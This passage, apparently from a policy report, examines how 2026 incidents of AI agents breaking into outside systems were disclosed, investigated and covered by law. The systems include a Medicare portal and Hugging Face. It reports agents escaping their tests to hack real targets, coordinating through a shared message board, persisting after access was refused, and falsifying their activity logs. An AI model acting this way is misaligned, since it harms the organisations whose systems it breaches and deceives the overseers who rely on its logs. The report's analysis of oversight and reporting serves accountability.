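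The Australian case is better documented. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Documents that ministers released in November, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew about it.

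OpenAI said it spent the delay "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that it was better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's e-mail (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI's decision to send it is some evidence against the calculation above, which favoured silence. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by September and may have expected the breach to be discovered anyway, but companies also have staff who want to do the right thing.

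Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic told two of the three affected organisations on 27 July but had not yet managed to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed anything. Anthropic's account does not mention telling any government.

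Much less is known about the other companies. Mission Local reports that Meta disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and that Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The evidence for the Google case is a brief mention in the Ukrainian local outlet bzh.life. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test in May, a claim that deserves caution until a better account appears. Some developers disclosed breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA, so the table is probably incomplete.

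### Who investigated

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI models, gave the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI invited them in. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not whether the staff who saw the June alert should have stopped the test.

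California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Senator Josh Hawley opened one in September. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the break-in probably did not prompt it. Members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI, with little success by September.

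The Australian government set up a task force to review the Medicare breach and ask whether anyone had broken the law. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic work, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Australian experts could examine the portal themselves but depended on OpenAI to explain what the agent had been doing and why.

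No public body in the United States had a standing duty to investigate such incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or assigning responsibility for investigating one. The White House's secret framework for new models also had no process for public reporting. Officials had presented it to companies in early August but let no one photograph the text, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

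The FBI can investigate hacking, but the main American hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack a practice target but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors might struggle to show who intended the break-in.

### The comparison with air accidents

After an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The board takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders and decides what to examine. The manufacturer lends its engineers to the investigation but cannot tell the board to ignore the maintenance records. The board then publishes what it thinks caused the crash. Like its British counterpart, it cannot punish anyone, but it can send recommendations to the transport secretary, who must reply within 90 days.

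An AI investigator with the same rights could have started with the June alert, which METR and Redwood agreed not to judge. It could also have compared OpenAI's records with Anthropic's, which no outside body had the right to do.

Aviation also learns from near misses through a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, where pilots and others report mistakes. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty. The events of May and June at OpenAI were near misses. A similar system might have alerted someone outside the company before July, if the staff who saw the events had thought them worth reporting.

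An AI investigator's job would be harder than an air crash investigator's because AI incidents can go unnoticed. Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach for 12 weeks. The investigator would need a rule requiring companies to keep logs and search them, as well as a great deal of computing power. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents, with help from its own models. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget for 2026 would last less than a month. An investigator would probably have to make the company pay for the search and then check samples of it.

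### Which rules would have applied?

Three laws require developers to report incidents to a public authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covered none of the cases in 2026.

| Law | Who must tell whom | How soon | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone may die or suffer serious injury | $1 million per violation |
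| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers tell a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk tell the AI Office | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, but California's emergency office told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was killed or injured in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

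The law's last category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to produce it. The state's officials did not read the law as covering the Hugging Face case. A lawyer could argue that the case qualified, because some agents falsified their logs during a test of hacking skill, not deception, but OpenAI could reply that the incident did not make a catastrophe more likely.

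The other cases would fail the same test. Even if California had received a report about Medicare, the law would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets state officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or victims. It exempts the reports from public records requests, though from 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without names.

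The fine is also small, at up to $1 million per violation according to O'Melveny. A purely self-interested company facing a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery would gain from reporting honestly only if the report cost it less than about $110,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

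California had rejected a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and made some unrequested model behaviour reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack raised that risk.

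RAISE has a much shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 but defines incidents similarly, so it might not have covered these cases even if it had already been in force.

The EU's reporting duty fits better. Under the code of practice, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, which for Hugging Face would have meant 25 July. The German website is probably the strongest case because the harm was in Europe. But lawyers and officials disagree about whether the act covers models during internal tests. The duty would not have helped Australia, because the reports go to European authorities.

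In August OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 that would address part of this problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This requirement would be valuable because developers would no longer benefit from not looking for such conduct. It would cover the Hugging Face case and at least the worst of Anthropic's three cases. It would probably also cover the Medicare case, if non-public statistics count as confidential. It would not cover the visa applications, because that model used a public form and did not break into anything.

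### People inside the company

Other remedies put someone inside the company who might notice an incident before it grows. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety audits (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). An auditor who read the right logs could have found the ignored alert at OpenAI, and could look for similar failures at Anthropic, Meta or Google. But an audit can't prevent an attack that happened months earlier.

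Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work at the company, could notice sooner. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September to let some in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If such evaluators had been at OpenAI in May with access to its test records, they would have had a better chance than any regulator of seeing what was happening. But the companies made these promises after the summer's break-ins, and no law requires the companies to give evaluators full access or lets evaluators take concerns to a government. OpenAI's limits on METR and Redwood suggest the terms would matter a lot.

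According to the California Legislature, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who work on serious safety risks and reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer worried about the May warning signs might not have been sure that either was true. Broader protection would have covered her in all of these cases, but the on-call staff in June do not seem to have thought there was much to report.

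### Who reads the report?

Reporting a break-in to a government may not help if the report goes to somebody who cannot use it, as what happened in Canberra suggests. OpenAI sent its e-mail to an address that Services Australia kept for tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, then rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate and switched off the portal.

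On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in the next day. Australia's AI Safety Institute also found out that day, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved it and warned that people would ask when it had been told. The public heard on 24 September. Officials who later complained about OpenAI's delay had also wanted time to establish the facts and control the news.

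The cyber team's low rating was defensible as a judgment of the damage to one portal, since the agent had seen little of value. An AI specialist might have been more interested in the fact that the agent kept trying after the portal refused it access, and in whether the same model had done this elsewhere. At least one person reading a report about loss of control needs to consider both.

California's emergency office would face a similar difficulty. It prepares for wildfires and earthquakes as well as cyberattacks. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports but gives it no power to stop a model. A lower threshold could also bring in more reports than a small team can handle. By October, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents.

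But reports can be useful even without a strong regulator. Services Australia switched off the portal within hours of confirming the flaw, so an earlier e-mail would have ended the exposure sooner. OpenAI's public statement in July led Anthropic to find its three incidents, with no official involved. The sceptic's argument is a reason to fund an expert recipient, but not to postpone reporting. A sensible rule would require the developer to warn the victim and a national AI testing body at the same time, then tell other developers once the victim has fixed the problem.

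The Super Intelligence Force was still working on a reporting system in November, and Australia planned AI safety legislation for 2027. If Australia gives a named body new powers and makes it accountable for them by September 2027, that would be evidence against the prediction that leaders delay accepting lasting duties after an incident.

### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** In practice the developers watched their own models, and sometimes missed what the agents were doing. The EU's AI Office has a duty to supervise the most capable models on its market, but no American or Australian body had a clear legal duty to look for escaped agents.

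2. **Who has a right to the facts?** California has a right to reports of a few very serious kinds of incident, and the AI Office can demand documents. Australia had no specific right to hear from OpenAI and learned of the Medicare breach when the company chose to write.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, by its own decision. Australian officials could switch off their portal but not the model.

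4. **Who has the staff and the money?** The companies do. The outside researchers had the expertise but worked within limits that OpenAI set, and public investigators would need either far more computing power or the right to make a developer search its own records.

5. **Who answers for failure?** Kwon apologised to Australia's parliament, and Services Australia's minister can face questions there about the missed e-mail. In the United States several authorities were investigating OpenAI, but no official had to explain why the government had not known about the warning signs in May.
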